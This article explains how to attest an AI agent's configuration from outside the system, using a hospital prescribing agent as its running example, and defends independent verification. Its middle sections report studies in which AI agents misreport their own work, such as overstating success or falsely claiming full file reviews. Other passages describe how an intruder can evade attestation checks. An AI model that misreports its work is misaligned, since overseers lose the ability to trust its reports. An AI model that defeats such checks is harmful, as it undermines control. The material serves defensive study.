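# Attesting an AI system's configuration before it runs, from outside the system

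## What it means to attest a system before it runs

In computer security, attestation means giving someone evidence of a machine's hardware and loaded software when they cannot inspect the machine themselves. Network operators already use it to decide which devices may connect. With an AI system, the aim is for a separate party or mechanism to measure the system's configuration before it starts, compare it with an approved version, sign the result, and block anything that does not match.

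Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent that reads a patient's chart and drafts a medication order, proposing a drug and a dose. A doctor signs or corrects the draft. The hospital's pharmacists spent weeks evaluating the agent before the hospital used it on any ward, and they were satisfied. The hospital now wants to know whether the agent starting today is the one the pharmacists evaluated.

The agent now running may not be the one the pharmacists evaluated, often for ordinary reasons. The vendor may have moved to a newer model. An engineer may have edited the agent's instructions to fix a formatting complaint and cut a line about kidney function in the process. Someone may have switched off the filter that blocks very high doses and forgotten to turn it back on. An intruder could also make any of these changes on purpose. In every case, the first few drafts of the morning would probably look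 normal. The pharmacists evaluated a whole configuration, meaning every component that can materially change the agent's behaviour: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the prompts, tools, filters and settings, the serving code that runs the model, and the state of the underlying hardware.

### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a hash, a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the agent's instructions gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design for running safety tests on AI models inside protected hardware, requires two properties of the function. Nobody should be able to work back from a hash to a file that produces it (pre-image resistance) or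 find two files with the same hash (collision resistance). If collisions were easy to find, someone could write a harmless prompt and a dangerous one that share a hash, get the harmless one approved and run the other.

A measurement is a hash of a component, taken to compare with an approved hash called the reference value. When the pharmacists finish their evaluation, the hospital hashes the weights, the prompt, the filter and the other components, and keeps the results as reference values. Each time the system starts after that, new measurements are compared with these values. Any change to a component fails the comparison, whether it is a stray space in the prompt or a full rewrite.

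A hash also doesn't show who produced it, so anyone who can write to the place where the hospital keeps its reference values could replace them. Digital signatures address this problem by having the signer use a private key to compute a signature over a message, which anyone with the matching public key can check. NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency, lists two assurances that a signature provides: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody has modified it since. A signature doesn't show that the message is true, so if a machine signs a false measurement, the hospital still receives a valid signature.

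Some of the mathematics behind today's signatures is in doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. This is a particular problem for attestation because part of its cryptography is built into chips. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the US National Security Agency told owners of national security systems on 2 December to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, since these may be hard or impossible to update after purchase. A hospital buying servers now could reasonably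 ask its supplier for the same protections.

A root of trust is the component the hospital must trust without further evidence, because nothing beneath it measures it. One definition in NIST's *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The root is usually hardware that holds a signing key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. A common example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, now often part of the main processor, that protects keys and signs with them under set conditions. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that attestation starts from hardware because an operating system under an attacker's control could otherwise send the same report as a sound one.

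A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". If the hospital rents its server from a cloud company, a TEE keeps that company's staff and software from reading or altering the agent while it runs. The TEE can also produce a signed report of what it loaded. But it doesn't improve the software it runs. Thomas and colleagues warn that Linux in a TEE is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else.

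### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. It is an informational document that defines roles and terms without prescribing a protocol, although people often call it the standard for remote attestation.

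Attestation involves three main roles. The attester produces evidence about its own state. The verifier appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy, and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on the result. In the hospital, the attester is the server with the agent on it, the verifier could be a service that an outside auditor runs, and the relying party is the ordering system, which decides whether to accept drafts from the agent. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a system not known to be in a good state. In their design, the relying party treats the attester as non-compliant by default until it receives an acceptable result.

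Somebody has to be able to enforce that refusal. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that publishes the TPM specification, makes this a condition of attestation having any effect: the verifier needs privileges that it can grant or withhold, and results that go into a log nobody reads do not make anything safer. (RATS would leave the final decision to the relying party. The requirement is the same either way.)

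Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into an attesting environment, which measures, and a target environment, which it measures. On the hospital's server, the target environment is the agent, with its weights, prompt, tools and filter. The attesting environment is the TPM together with the component that supplies its values, because a TPM collects nothing by itself. The two environments need to be isolated from each other so that the agent cannot tamper with the attesting environment or forge evidence about itself.

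Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, writes the evidence for an AI system as a short formula. The setting is a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals, but the formula carries over:

report = Sign_CPU(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp)

Here M is the combined measurement of the model weights, the prompt template, the scoring rubric, the running code and the security settings. The symbol ‖ joins strings end to end, and the nonce is an unpredictable number that the checking party has just sent. The checking party then verifies that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that M matches the approved value, and that the nonce is the one it sent. Without the nonce, someone at the hospital could record Monday's good report and replay it on Tuesday while a different agent was running.

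In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) credits RATS with separating the party that judges the measurements from the party that supplies them. That is correct as a description of roles, but the roles need not belong to different organisations. Birkholz and colleagues let a single entity hold any combination of them, so a vendor could run the agent, the verifier and the ordering system and still use every RATS term correctly.

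### Attestation, evaluation and certification

Attestation establishes which system this is, evaluation measures how it behaves, and certification determines whether it meets a standard. The pharmacists evaluated the agent when they gave it old charts and counted the dangerous drafts. To certify the agent, a body would use those counts, along with whatever else a standard for prescribing software requires, to decide whether it passes. Checking that the server's measurements match when it starts this morning is attestation, which provides no new information about how the agent prescribes.

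According to Bicakci, attestation can show that the declared model and rubric processed an unaltered proposal, but not that the score was fair. A badly trained model that runs consistently will give "attestable but poor evaluations". Likewise, a wrong dosing rule in the hospital's prompt would pass attestation every morning if it was there on the day of approval.

Each activity depends on the others. The Trusted Computing Group observes that a hash of some software is meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. If the pharmacists had never tested the agent, the hospital would learn from a matching measurement only that it has the same unknown agent as yesterday. If nobody attests the agent, the pharmacists' findings may describe a system that the hospital no longer runs.

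### The design in three claims

The certified system is the AI system whose configuration someone vouches for, including everything that it or its operator can change while it runs. The perimeter is the line around that system. The certifier is the mechanism, and the organisation behind it, that judges the evidence and issues the signed verdict. This verdict covers only the configuration. Certification in the ordinary sense determines whether the agent also meets a clinical standard, though one organisation might do both jobs.

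The design rests on three claims: the configuration is fixed before execution; the verdict comes from outside the perimeter; and the certifier and the certified system are disjoint, meaning nothing inside the certified system can change anything the verdict depends on. No single founding text sets out all three, and they have rather different origins.

The idea of fixing a system's configuration before it runs comes from measured boot, which records what a computer loads as it starts. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then does the same for the operating system kernel. The measurements go into registers in the TPM. Software cannot overwrite these registers directly and can only extend them. Thomas and colleagues explain that, to extend a register, the TPM joins its old value to the new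 measurement, hashes the pair, and stores the result.

u = hash(v ‖ w)

If the hospital's server extends one register with the bootloader, then the kernel, then the agent, the final value depends on all three and on their order. A bad component that loads late can extend the register again but cannot undo the earlier extensions. To restore the approved value, an attacker would need an input that hashes to it, which pre-image resistance rules out. Some of the registers also reset only when the machine loses power, so the attacker cannot clear them while it is running.

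Sokolov tried adding a model to such a chain, using a software-emulated TPM and a stand-in digest in place of real weights. The checking program accepted the approved state, flagged a mismatch when given a different digest, and rejected an old report replayed against a new nonce. Because the TPM was emulated, this demonstrates the protocol but doesn't test how well real hardware would resist an attack. Measured boot only keeps a record. The seal, a signed record of the approved configuration, prevents a mismatched agent from running because it is tied to a key or permission that the agent gets only when its measurements match.

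The outside verdict comes from an independent audit. Sokolov compares it to an aircraft's flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The airline controls neither step, and people can believe the recording without taking the crew's word for it. Bicakci similarly asks that a party separate from the agency run the verifier in the grant-scoring design. An agency that maintains its own list of approved hashes also has a conflict of interest, as would a hospital that both edits the agent's prompt and decides which prompts are approved.

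Disjointness has a less direct precedent in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that certification bodies test whether AI systems reliably avoid falsehoods. Evans and colleagues noted that it would be hard to know whether a developer later deployed the same system it gave the evaluators, and hard for users to tell whether the system in front of them was certified. They connected this problem to remote attestation and knew of no general solution without assuming that some part of the remote hardware or software is trustworthy. Their example was code running on the hardware of a trusted third party, who could then check it. They did not state disjointness as a condition, but a third party's machine is useful here because the developer does not control it.

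Evans and colleagues also offered a fallback that needs no special hardware, which is to audit occasionally and impose severe penalties for deploying the wrong system. Users could check that a known company deployed the system, that the company claims certification for it, that a recognised body did certify one of the company's systems, and that the company has never had a certification revoked. Evans and colleagues called this a strong indication but not an absolute guarantee. All four things can be true of the hospital's vendor even when the wrong agent starts.

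Schnabl and colleagues later proposed a technical answer, in which a TEE fetches the signed audit records from a public log, hashes the model as the provider loads it, and aborts if the hash differs from the audited one. Their prototype ran a compressed eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors at 21.7 times the cost of running it on a graphics chip, though they expected an overhead nearer five times with suitable graphics hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) described this kind of check as very close to production-ready, estimated that it was one to four years from feasibility, and left open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough for it. Parts of it are already on the market. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a TEE and has a publicly checkable policy on which versions of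 the model, runtime and system prompt are approved. These systems still rely on the assumption that Evans and colleagues identified. In the prototype, everyone has to trust Amazon, which supplies the hardware.

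## Why a system's word about itself is weak evidence

If the hospital could rely on the agent's statements about itself, it would not need to trust Amazon, a chip maker or an auditor. Staff could ask the agent each morning which version it is, or the agent's own software could hash the prompt, compare the hash with the approved one and display a green tick. Both are forms of self-attestation, in which a system controls the statement about its own state and any check of that statement.

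### The same report from an intact system and a tampered one

Suppose an intruder takes over the operating system on the hospital's server and removes the dose filter. When the hospital requests the filter's hash, the compromised operating system can hash an untouched copy kept on disk and send the same result an intact server would have sent. Adding a nonce to the request doesn't help, because the operating system can compute a fresh answer with any nonce. A signature doesn't help either if the signing key is in ordinary memory, where the intruder can use it. This problem led Thomas and colleagues to start from hardware, and they write that reliable attestation "seems hopeless" without hardware support.

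Some invented numbers show how much the hospital loses. Take 1,000 server starts, 100 of them after tampering, so that the chance of tampering before any check is 10%. If every server reports "intact", all 1,000 pass, and the chance that a passing server has been tampered with is still 10%. Now take an outside check that passes 2% of tampered servers and 99% of intact ones. Two tampered servers and 891 intact ones pass, and the chance falls to 2 in 893, or about 0.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

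P(tampered | pass) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0022

A check helps a hospital tell whether a server has been tampered with only if intact and tampered servers pass it at different rates. Both pass a self-report at the same rate, so the hospital learns nothing from it, even if it asks for the report a hundred times.

Both rates matter. Thomas and colleagues treat attestation as a game that the adversary wins whenever the appraiser accepts a corrupted system, and they point out that an appraiser who rejects everything always wins. But such an appraiser would leave the hospital with no agent. The 2% figure holds only while the tampering cannot reach the outside check. If an intruder can rewrite that check too, the figure rises to 100%, and the hospital is back at about 10%.

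This example uses the worst possible self-report, in which a change never appears. Real self-reports are sometimes better, and researchers have measured several kinds.

### What language models report about themselves

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 language models "What model are you?" ten times each, through the interfaces that other programs use to call them. Only 8% of the 250 answers named the exact model. Another 56.4% were correct but incomplete, often giving just the company or model family, and 35.6% were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 answered that it was GPT-5 in all ten trials, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered that it was GPT-4o-mini in all ten, so a consistent answer is no sign of a correct one. These errors need no intruder. A model has no instrument for reading its own weights file, and it generates the answer to this question as it generates any other text, from its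 training and its prompt. (Yan and colleagues took the model name in each request as the truth, which means relying on the provider's word.)

Other results show more accurate self-reports. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model name. Such answers might reveal that the hospital's vendor had switched to another company's model, but would not reveal a newer model from the same family or a missing line about kidney function.

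A model's answer about its identity can expose a substitution, but it is very weak evidence if somebody has tried to influence it. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) audited 96 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, by comparing their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" with profiles of known models. Ninety-two matched the model the provider claimed to serve. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4 instead, and the model also named itself Gemma 4. Evidently nobody had instructed it to say it was Llama 4 Maverick, though one line in the system prompt might have been enough. *STEMMA* (2026) reports that models given adversarial prompts claimed to come from other companies, mostly ones such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

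Models also report on their own conduct. The hospital's agent might note on each draft order that it checked the patient's kidney results. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, the most common problem was overstated success. One agent reported that it had fixed a database fault when its repair routine was discarding every instruction it was supposed to run.

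Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review collections of files and recorded which files each one opened. Reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file, but even by this lenient measure the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. The agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

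A claim can be right most of the time and still carry almost no information. *CURA* (2026) gives figures for two agents that operate a computer through its screen. The stronger agent declared success on 331 tasks and was right about 80.7% of them, but it succeeded on 80.3% of all tasks (290 of 361), so its declaration barely changed the odds of success. It never declared failure. The weaker agent's reports were less accurate but more informative. It declared failure 142 times, and 44.9% of its success claims were right, compared with an overall success rate of 31.3%.

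*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) gives an example close to the constant self-report in the calculation above. On web tasks that the researchers had deliberately made harder, four of six text-based agents declared the task complete in 99–100% of runs, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one case, an agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message from the network and stopped without checking the order. The agent reported what it had seen, but someone else had altered its environment. The same could happen to an honest agent on a compromised server.

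*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that having a second model review the first one's statement adds no support by itself. The paper separates tools that generate claims, such as language models, from tools that observe the world (a database query, a sensor) and tools that compute a result by verified steps. It holds that a claim gains no support from passing through a second model unless a new observation or an established rule of inference enters along the way. If the hospital's agent writes that the filter is on and a second model finds the statement plausible, the statement has no more support than before, because neither model has checked the filter.

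Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion that using models as judges is "structurally unsound" goes too far if it means that a model's judgement can never be evidence. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra, itself a language model, and gave it each work report together with the records of the session. The detector scored 93% against human labels on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure. It could compare each report with the records, which are the new observations that Romanchuk and Bondar ask for.

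### Checks inside the agent's own process

Ordinary code can inspect a configuration more reliably than a language model can describe it. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a set of security checks for agents that work across organisations and tested them in a simulation. One check compares the model, a chosen tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions just before the agent's model runs. It cut the success rate of attempts to substitute a different model from 100% to zero. The substitute model did the job, so its behaviour did not reveal the swap. The check also raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100% when the attacker altered the system prompt.

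Nguyen and Husain did not sign the results of this check. They write that a signature "would add nothing here" because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement in the simulation. When a single process measures, signs and checks, any code that can falsify the measurement can do so before the process signs it.

The software package that Nguyen and Husain released alongside the simulation sends signed reports between organisations, but the machine hosting the calling agent generates them. They accept that this catches unauthorised changes on a trustworthy host but not false reports from a compromised one. They name TPMs and TEEs as ways to strengthen the design, but their prototype uses neither.

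In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) call checks inside the agent's process the most common approach in practice and structurally the weakest. The check and the agent share a failure domain, meaning that one fault or intrusion can disable both. The same team edits both, often under the same pressure. At the hospital, the engineer who cut the line about kidney function might see the check fail, assume the stored hash is out of date and replace it. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds outside controls of the kind they recommend, and their paper offers design reasoning but no measured outcomes. Their point about shared failure doesn't depend on measurements, since it follows from where the code runs.

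The best argument for these checks is that most changes to a hospital's agent are probably accidents, and an accident usually leaves the check working. Suppose that of the 100 altered servers in the earlier example, 80 were changed by mistake and 20 by an intruder who also disabled the check. A check that catches 95% of the mistakes misses 4 of those servers and all 20 of the intruder's. If every intact server passes, 24 of the 924 passing servers are altered, or 2.6%, down from 10%. That is a large improvement for a few lines of code, so the check is well worth having. But 20 of those 24 servers were altered deliberately, and running the same check more often will not find them.

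### Logs from the agent's own platform

Many organisations rely on logs, which they copy to a central store where nobody can alter them. *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, an opinion piece about AI agents, argues that such a store protects a record only after it arrives. The agent's platform generates the record before then, so if the platform writes "dose filter: on" while the filter is off, the store will preserve a false record.

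A log's value as evidence depends on who could have falsified it, so the piece goes too far in holding that self-reporting is not evidence at all. In the experiments by Smyth and colleagues, software outside the model recorded every tool call, inside containers that the researchers ran, so a model that falsely reported reading a file could not add that file to the list. Such a log is good evidence against a model that overstates its work, but poor evidence against the operator, who runs the logging software.

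Cryptography can make a log harder to change later. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the organisation signs every entry with its own key. Their tests caught any edit to an existing entry but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Anyone who holds the organisation's key could also write a whole new log that passes every check.

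Oswal and Cadeddu admit that their own product has the same weakness. An operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the record. They therefore let customers export the record and check it with an independent tool, since a customer who had exported an earlier copy could show that the two versions differ. "The verifier must run somewhere we do not," they write. The tool can establish that the record is authentic and complete, but not that the platform recorded the truth.

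### Timing a machine that has no trusted hardware

In the 2000s, researchers tried to get trustworthy evidence from machines without protected hardware. Their idea was that faking the evidence would take a machine extra time. SWATT, by Arvind Seshadri and others, applied this idea to small embedded devices, and *Pioneer* (2005), by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, extended it to an Intel Pentium computer.

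In Pioneer, an outside computer called the dispatcher sends a random nonce to the untrusted machine and starts a clock. A small routine on that machine uses the nonce to compute a checksum over the routine's own code. The dispatcher has a copy of the routine, so it can compute the correct checksum too. It accepts the machine's answer only if the checksum is correct and arrives within the expected time. The routine then uses the nonce again to hash the program being checked, sends the hash to the dispatcher and starts the program.

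An attacker who alters the routine can store a clean copy elsewhere in memory and redirect the checksum to read that copy. But redirecting each read takes extra instructions, and over a long computation the delay becomes noticeable. Pioneer also let its owners replace a broken algorithm by updating software. Seshadri and colleagues pointed out that the TPMs of the time depended on SHA-1, a hash function whose collision resistance had already failed, and that fixing them meant physically replacing the hardware.

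The method depended on many assumptions. The dispatcher had to know the processor model, its clock speed and its memory latency. The machine could have only one processor, which nobody had sped up, and the attacker could not touch the hardware. The machine also could not contact any other computer during the test, because a faster one could compute the answer for it. The most awkward assumption was that no faster routine could compute the same checksum, since an attacker who had one could use the saved time to cheat. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledged that proving this was an open problem.

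*Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post published the same month as the Pioneer paper, argued that VMware's virtual machine software already showed the scheme to be vulnerable. Such software runs beneath the operating system, and the post argued that Seshadri and colleagues had dismissed this threat on unfounded assumptions. In their paper on *Conqueror*, a later scheme of the same type, Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi also noted that Pioneer did not cover attackers at this level and that researchers had found other ways to defeat it. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) carried out working attacks on commercial sensors. One assembled malicious behaviour from fragments of the legitimate code already in memory, and another compressed the legitimate code to make room for the attacker's. They also broke SWATT and argued that schemes of this kind would be hard to repair.

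Timing has not disappeared as an idea. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, call SWATT and Pioneer largely heuristic, because neither puts a firm lower limit on the work an attacker must do. Their own system fills a device's fast memory with a known snapshot and makes the device evaluate a random polynomial over all of it, in an unpredictable order, hundreds of times. Hidden code then has no room in fast memory and must move in and out of slower storage. If the hidden code takes up S bytes, the slower storage transfers B bytes a second and the test makes N passes, the verifier can detect the code when

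N × S / B > timing noise

The prototype scanned 192 kilobytes in about ten seconds, using 500 passes, and could detect a single malicious instruction. It still needs a fixed clock speed, a baseline measured in advance, peripherals that cannot write to memory during the test, and a tamper-proof microcontroller wired to the device to do the timing. A hospital that rents a server in a distant data centre could meet almost none of these requirements.

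Software-only attestation removed the trusted chip from the machine under test, but even in its most ambitious form it was not quite self-attestation, because an outside party still issued the random challenge, timed the response and held the correct answer.

### Evidence from inside, checking from outside

The best reply to this argument is that a system can produce good evidence about itself if someone else checks it and a tampered system could not have produced the same evidence.

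In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, the supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a stated rule, such as never reading memory that belongs to other programs. The recipient runs a small checker that compares the proof with the code before letting the code run. This works even if the supplier is careless or hostile, because a bad proof fails the check.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the underlying cryptography holds, a false statement has a negligible chance of passing. Nguyen and Husain mention one scheme, BAID, that uses such proofs to show which program an agent is running. For the hospital's agent, a proof could let the vendor keep the model's weights private while showing that a particular draft came from running the approved model on a particular chart, though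 cost is a separate obstacle.

In the earlier calculation, a proof of this kind brings the pass rate for tampered systems close to zero, even though the suspect system produced all the evidence. It also limits Thomas and colleagues' argument, because a tampered operating system can falsify any report it is free to compose, but it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. The hospital may not need trusted hardware inside the server to check facts about a computation that can be stated precisely and proved. It still needs a checker that the vendor cannot modify, an approved value to compare with, and confidence in the mathematics. A proof about the model's computation would not cover a dose filter that runs afterwards unless the statement being proved included the filter.

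Less formal evidence can work on the same principle. Yan and colleagues tested 25 models, which named themselves exactly in only 8% of their answers, yet ten multiple-choice questions about their preferences identified the right model 99% of the time. Both tests relied on the models' answers, but the second compared them with profiles the researchers had collected beforehand, so no model had to know its own name. This is weaker than a proof, since a provider who knew the questions might train or prompt a substitute to give the expected answers.

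The TPM sits inside the hospital's server, and its reports travel through an operating system that may be compromised. But that operating system cannot extract the TPM's signing key or restore an earlier register value, so the hospital can accept evidence from inside the server. The root of trust that makes the evidence hard to fake and the comparison with the approved values must both be out of reach of the agent and of anyone who can change it.

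## Drawing the perimeter and testing for separation

To check whether a certifier is out of the agent's reach, the hospital can write two lists and compare them. The first, W, contains everything that the agent, or anyone who controls it, can change. The second, D, contains everything the certifier's verdict depends on. The certifier passes if the lists have no item in common:

W ∩ D = ∅

This formulation is new and no standard contains it. RATS requires that the agent not be able to falsify its own measurements. The formulation extends that rule to the later steps, including comparing the measurements with approved hashes and signing the verdict. The lists are also stricter, since Birkholz and colleagues allow an attester to combine the measuring and measured environments.

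### Making the lists

An item belongs in D only if changing it could make the certifier pass an unapproved configuration. The verdict depends on the agent's prompt, but D excludes it because changing the prompt produces a mismatched hash and a refusal. If D included the prompt, no certifier could pass the separation test, because the engineers can edit the prompt. D also excludes the network cable between the server and the auditor, because if someone cuts it, no evidence arrives and the ordering system refuses the agent by default. D includes the file of approved hashes, the program that takes the measurements, the verifier's policy, the source of its nonces and the key that signs its verdicts.

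The hospital could then work through six steps:

1. Name everyone who controls the agent, such as the vendor's engineers and the hospital's own system administrators.
2. List what the agent and each of these people can change directly. This is the start of W.
3. Add whatever those items can change in turn, and repeat until nothing new appears. An engineer who can edit a build script can change every program that the script builds.
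4. List what the verdict depends on directly, then what each of those items depends on, down to the hardware. This is D.
5. Compare the lists. If nobody can establish who controls an item in D, count it as shared.
6. Repair each overlap and start again, because a repair usually adds components to D.

Unknown items count as shared, because otherwise a vendor could pass by withholding information. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses the same rule in its proposed method for grading the independence of audits of AI agents: "unknown is not independent".

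Permissions are easy to overlook. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) study AI agents that test software written by other agents. They require that the program directing the builder be unable to start, configure or stop the verifier. At the hospital, an engineer with no access to the auditor's code might still be able to change a setting that controls which components the verifier skips. That setting would be in both W and D.

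The check that Nguyen and Husain built into the agent's own process fails this test. It also does not measure the program files, the container or the host machine.

### Shared parts that nobody inside can change

A certifier that passes this test is weakly disjoint from the certified system, but the two may still share parts. Suppose the hospital's server and the auditor's verifier use processors from the same manufacturer. Neither the agent nor the vendor can alter the processors' design, so it isn't in W. But a flaw in that design could affect both machines, and an outsider who discovered it could attack both.

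Strong disjointness also rules this out. If U is everything the certified system depends on, the condition becomes:

(W ∪ U) ∩ D = ∅

Few real systems could meet it. The prominent TEE designs that Bicakci names come from only three companies, Intel, AMD and Arm, and the strength of the evidence depends partly on trust in the hardware vendor's attestation service. Other shared parts are less visible. The Linux machine that Thomas and colleagues used starts with a small program signed by Microsoft, because standard firmware requires that signature. A hospital and an auditor that run Linux on ordinary servers may therefore both depend on Microsoft. They may also rent from the same cloud company or use the same compiler, which could introduce the same flaw into the agent's serving code and the verifier.

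Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an AI auditor's separation from the system it audits on a scale from 0 to 3. An auditor gets 0 if it has the same model, tools and hosting as the system, and 2 if the model family, vendor and tools all differ and the two share at most the cloud. A 3 requires that they share no learned component, or that the important checks are deterministic and anyone can repeat them without the audited party's help. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence on a separate scale, and even evidence with the top grade does not reveal a compromise of the hardware root of trust.

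Removing every shared component would not make failures independent either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If the hospital gave the vendor and the auditor the same wrong dose limit, both could build it into their systems, and no list of components would reveal the error.

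Weak disjointness is therefore the requirement a hospital can enforce. The hospital should at least know which parts remain shared, and it can reduce them where that is easy.

### The measuring program on the same machine

The verifier can be in another building, but some program has to read the agent's files and memory, and that program usually runs on the agent's server. Thomas and colleagues faced this problem with an email gateway that passes messages from a restricted network to an open one. They needed to know whether an intruder had altered the server's kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls memory, files and every running program.

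They used LKIM, the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer, which inspects the running kernel's code and data structures, such as the table that directs programs' requests to kernel functions. An intruder who wants to keep control of the kernel has to change some of this code or data, so LKIM can find the change without knowing how the intruder got in.

The kernel is in both W and D. The current version of LKIM gets its data from the kernel, so its report is reliable only if the kernel is sound. This is circular, because the report is supposed to establish whether the kernel is sound. A rootkit (malware that hides in the kernel) could recognise LKIM's requests and return clean data. LKIM and IMA, a part of the kernel that checks program files before they run, also depend on each other. IMA ensures that the program starting as LKIM really is LKIM, while LKIM checks that nobody has altered IMA. Thomas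 and colleagues showed that a corrupted kernel can disable IMA, which would let an intruder replace LKIM with a dummy that always reports a healthy kernel.

Older versions of LKIM avoided the first cycle. The kernel ran in one virtual machine and LKIM ran in another, with read-only access to the kernel's memory, so even a sophisticated rootkit could not falsify what LKIM read. This relied on Xen, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into several virtual machines). Linux now rarely runs on Xen, and it often runs without any hypervisor.

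Thomas and colleagues propose, but have not built, a modern equivalent using AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine and divides its memory into four privilege levels. The kernel would run at level 2 and LKIM at level 3, which has fewer privileges. LKIM could read the kernel's memory but not write to it, and the kernel could not access LKIM's memory. So a measuring program doesn't need more privileges than the system it measures, only memory that the system cannot write to.

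Moving LKIM to a separate virtual machine removes its dependence on the kernel it measures, but LKIM still depends on the hypervisor and the hardware. The hospital therefore still has to find out who can change the hypervisor.

### Five design maxims

The LKIM cycle breaks one of five maxims that Thomas and colleagues drew from their work:

1. Limit how components can interact, so that the attested properties depend only on a few predictable parts that can be measured. A verdict on the hospital's dose filter shouldn't depend on its printer software.
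2. Measure long-running services again while they run if they handle untrusted input. A process that handles one message and then exits doesn't need this, because any damage ends with it.
3. Don't let attestation depend on a secret that a brief intrusion could expose. The intruder could keep using the secret after leaving.
4. Make each attestation show that it came from intact attestation software on a machine that started correctly. Otherwise a signature might cover a measurement that nobody took.
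5. Arrange dependencies without cycles, and measure lower layers before the layers that rely on them. An attacker who wants to falsify a result must then corrupt a lower layer in the short time after its own measurement.

Their system also departs from the third maxim. A TPM holds the key that signs the evidence, but standard Linux has no suitable way for the TPM to identify the program requesting a signature. Thomas and colleagues therefore made the legitimate program present a secret, which must be in memory when the program uses it. A rootkit could copy the secret, restore the kernel so that it passes the next check, and keep requesting signatures. They recommend changing Linux so that the TPM can identify the requesting program without a secret.

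### What the attacker can do

What belongs in W depends on the attacker's abilities. The attacker that Thomas and colleagues assume is strong. It can log in with full administrator rights, replace files, start the machine in any state it likes (though the TPM's registers will then show different values), read network traffic and send crafted messages. It can also corrupt the running kernel and quickly restore it. They set four limits:

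- The attacker cannot alter the hardware or the firmware that starts the machine, even through the supply chain.
- Some programs and files remain off limits even to an administrator, because the kernel enforces fixed security rules. The attacker must corrupt the kernel to get past them.
- The attacker cannot time a fast corruption to coincide with an attestation.
- The attacker does not tailor its attack to the two known weaknesses, the LKIM cycles and the secret in memory.

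Thomas and colleagues used a formal model to search for sequences of corruption and repair that would get a bad component past the appraiser. They found none that worked within all four limits, but loosening any one lets an attack succeed. They could remove the fourth limit, but not the others, by putting LKIM in a separate virtual machine and changing how programs identify themselves to the TPM. They consider the other three reasonable.

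The first limit is less reasonable when the vendor hosts the agent on its own machines, because the party being examined then owns the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust only devices on the premises of the verifier's owner. A hospital whose vendor hosts the agent should put the server in W unless it has good evidence that the hardware can resist attacks by the vendor.

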